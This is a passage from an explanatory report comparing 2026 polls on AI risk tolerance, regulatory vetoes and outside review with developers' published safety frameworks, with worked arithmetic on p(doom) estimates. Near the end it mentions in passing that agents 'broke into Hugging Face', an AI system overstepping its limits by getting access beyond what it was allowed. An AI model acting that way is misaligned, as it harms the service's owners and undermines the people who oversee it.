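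Concern about concentrated power could lead people to favour open release. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 65% said that the power superhuman AI would concentrate in its creators was a good reason not to develop it, and supporters of open models argue that they reduce the power of the largest companies. A fair poll would have to state both the danger of open release and this benefit. Until someone runs one, there is no known majority view to compare with Meta's practice.

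Most Americans also support developers' right to say no to customers, including the US government. A poll of February 25, 2026 appears in *调查:大多数美国人认为应该允许科技公司设定人工智能限制* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry. In the poll, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to keep their technology from uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and 29% sided with the military. Two thirds said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees.

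The government was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, and 47% called penalising the company overreach, so some of these answers may reflect views of the Trump administration. They are still hard to reconcile with the 80% who want a federal veto, unless people want each side to be able to stop the other from doing something dangerous.

### How much risk would people accept?

Whether a developer has dealt with a danger depends on how much risk remains and how much people will tolerate. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) summarises the most direct study of that tolerance, a 2025 survey of 933 Australians by Noetel and his colleagues at the University of Queensland. In the survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. 80% favoured delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a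 majority supported even a fifty-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for an end to climate change and twenty extra years of life.

That refusal is stricter than a person's own survival would justify. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years and the catastrophe, if it comes, kills them at once. With probability p of catastrophe, accepting the offer gives them more expected years of life as long as

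(1 − p) × (40 + 20) > 40

which holds for any p below one third. At 1% they would expect 59.4 years instead of 40. Half of the respondents refused anyway. They may have been thinking of their children and everyone else, or doubted that the benefits would come. Some may simply have rejected the idea of gambling with a catastrophe. In the last case the figure of 1% has little meaning, because they would also have refused 0.1%.

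The answers on delay depend heavily on what respondents took "catastrophe" to mean. If a catastrophe kills N people and earlier AI would save D lives a year through better medicine, a ten-year delay saves lives on balance when

0.045 × N > 10 × D

If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the delay is worthwhile unless AI would save more than 36 million lives a year, which is over half of all annual deaths worldwide. If it would kill 1 million, the delay is worthwhile only if AI would save fewer than 4,500 lives a year, and advanced AI could easily save more. Supporting the delay therefore makes sense if the catastrophe is close to extinction, but much less sense for a smaller disaster.

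Noetel's headline ratio has the same weakness. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so a risk 4,000 times as high means 600,000 deaths a year. The lowest estimate he cites from expert forecasters is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. For that risk to average 600,000 deaths a year, the catastrophe would have to kill about 2.2 billion people. The gap between what Australians expect and what forecasters fear is real, but its size depends on the assumed death toll.

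Developers publish little that can be compared with these answers. SaferAI found that almost none of them gives a number for how much risk it accepts. xAI sets numerical limits, but they apply to its model's answers, not to the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic calls the risk from misaligned models "low", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. California's law defines a catastrophe but doesn't set an acceptable probability of one.

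The public record does contain estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects some published values of *p(doom)*, slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or nearly does.

| Who | Figure | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 94% of Australians (Noetel) | as safe as aviation, or safer | a standard people expect |
| Half of Australians (Noetel) | not even 1% | a risk people refuse |
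| Almost all developers (SaferAI) | no figure | the risk they accept |
| Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | about 10–25% | an estimate |
| Expert forecasters (Noetel) | 2–12% by 2100 | an estimate |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | about 3% by 2100 | an estimate |

Comparing the 10–25% with the 1% shows that these executives say the industry as a whole is running a risk that a large part of the public would refuse, if half of Australians are any guide. It does not show that the companies accept ten times the risk that the public refuses. *The Economics of p(doom)* remarks that the three company heads have continued to develop AI despite their estimates, but a chief executive may believe that most of the danger comes from other developers and that stopping alone would not reduce it. The estimates also vary widely, and the same paper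 attributes one below 0.01% to Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts such dangers.

A broader expert survey defines catastrophe more loosely, for example as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Researchers consulted 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk if development continues as usual.

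The 18 risks are not independent, but if they were, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Also, $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. Still, these experts see far more risk than the Australians said they would accept. The experts named AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies as the most responsible for dealing with it.

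### Where the public is not stricter

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, voters preferred guardrails to a temporary ban, the strictest policy offered, by 66% to 21%. Those guardrails are close to what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already promise, but they would be compulsory. Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, interpreted its 2024 poll similarly, telling TIME that people think giving the industry free rein is risky but do not see stopping AI development as an option.

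In Gallup's survey, 53% said that companies should agree on a shared set of rules, almost as many as the 54% who wanted the government to make them. Shared rules would still be stricter than today's, which each developer writes for itself. The European code of practice and the White House accord are steps toward shared rules.

The majority for outside control looks less secure in a December 2025 Fox News poll, which had a better sample than most. Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file, mostly through live telephone interviews. Voters were split between oversight by Congress and self-monitoring by the industry, whereas the AI Policy Institute found 62% to 24% support for government-led standards. One possible explanation is that Fox News named Congress, which is unpopular, while the AI Policy Institute named "the federal government" and reminded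 people of risks to national security. If so, public support for outside checks depends partly on which institution would do the checking.

At least one developer's chief executive, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, now wants officials to be able to block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. The polls on a veto cover only release, so nobody knows whether the 80% who support a veto would extend it to training and internal use.

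### Objections to the comparison

Nearly all these polls ask what the law should require, not what a company's own policy should be. A person can want a rule that binds every developer without wanting Anthropic to stop while OpenAI carries on, and Anthropic cites the same collective action problem in its defence. This is a good reason not to read the figures as criticism of any one company, but a weaker reason to ignore the gap between public opinion and company practice. Where no law applies, the company's own policy decides what happens, and developers can do some of what people want without a law. They can publish more, let outsiders choose which tests to run, or give an independent body the power to hold up a release. Some poll questions are also about the companies themselves. Reuters and Ipsos found that about three in four Americans think AI firms are not doing enough.

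Respondents may also be asking for safeguards that already exist because they don't know about them. Large majorities rejected voluntary review and company-led standards even after reading what these involve, which partly answers this concern. The Future of Life Institute also found that people who scored high on its AI quiz called more strongly for heavily regulated development, while those who scored low were more likely to rely on the companies for guidance. If ignorance were producing the demand for rules, low scorers should have made the stronger calls for regulation.

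Frequent users, people who work in technology and self-described experts in the same survey had views similar to those of the low scorers. They supported regulation but were more open to a role for the companies. The quiz tested knowledge of what AI can do, not what developers do about its dangers, so the result does not show how people would react to a full account of a safety framework.

The verdicts in the table also depend on the date, because developers moved both towards and away from majority opinion during 2026. In January, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, which brought its written rules fairly close to the pause that almost two thirds of adults supported, but it had no embedded evaluators. By December it had dropped the promise, which moved it away from the majority on what happens when a danger is found, and had given six METR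 employees wide access to its work, which moved it closer on who checks for dangers. OpenAI tightened its practice after July, and by August it planned to rewrite the framework that the table relies on.

Verasight asked about independent review in June 2026, before agents broke into Hugging Face and before either company had embedded evaluators, so the same question might draw a different answer now. Timing matters least for the conclusion about who can block an American release, since no leading developer gave outsiders that power at any point in the year. In Europe, the situation changed on August 2, when the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules and order a developer to withdraw a model.
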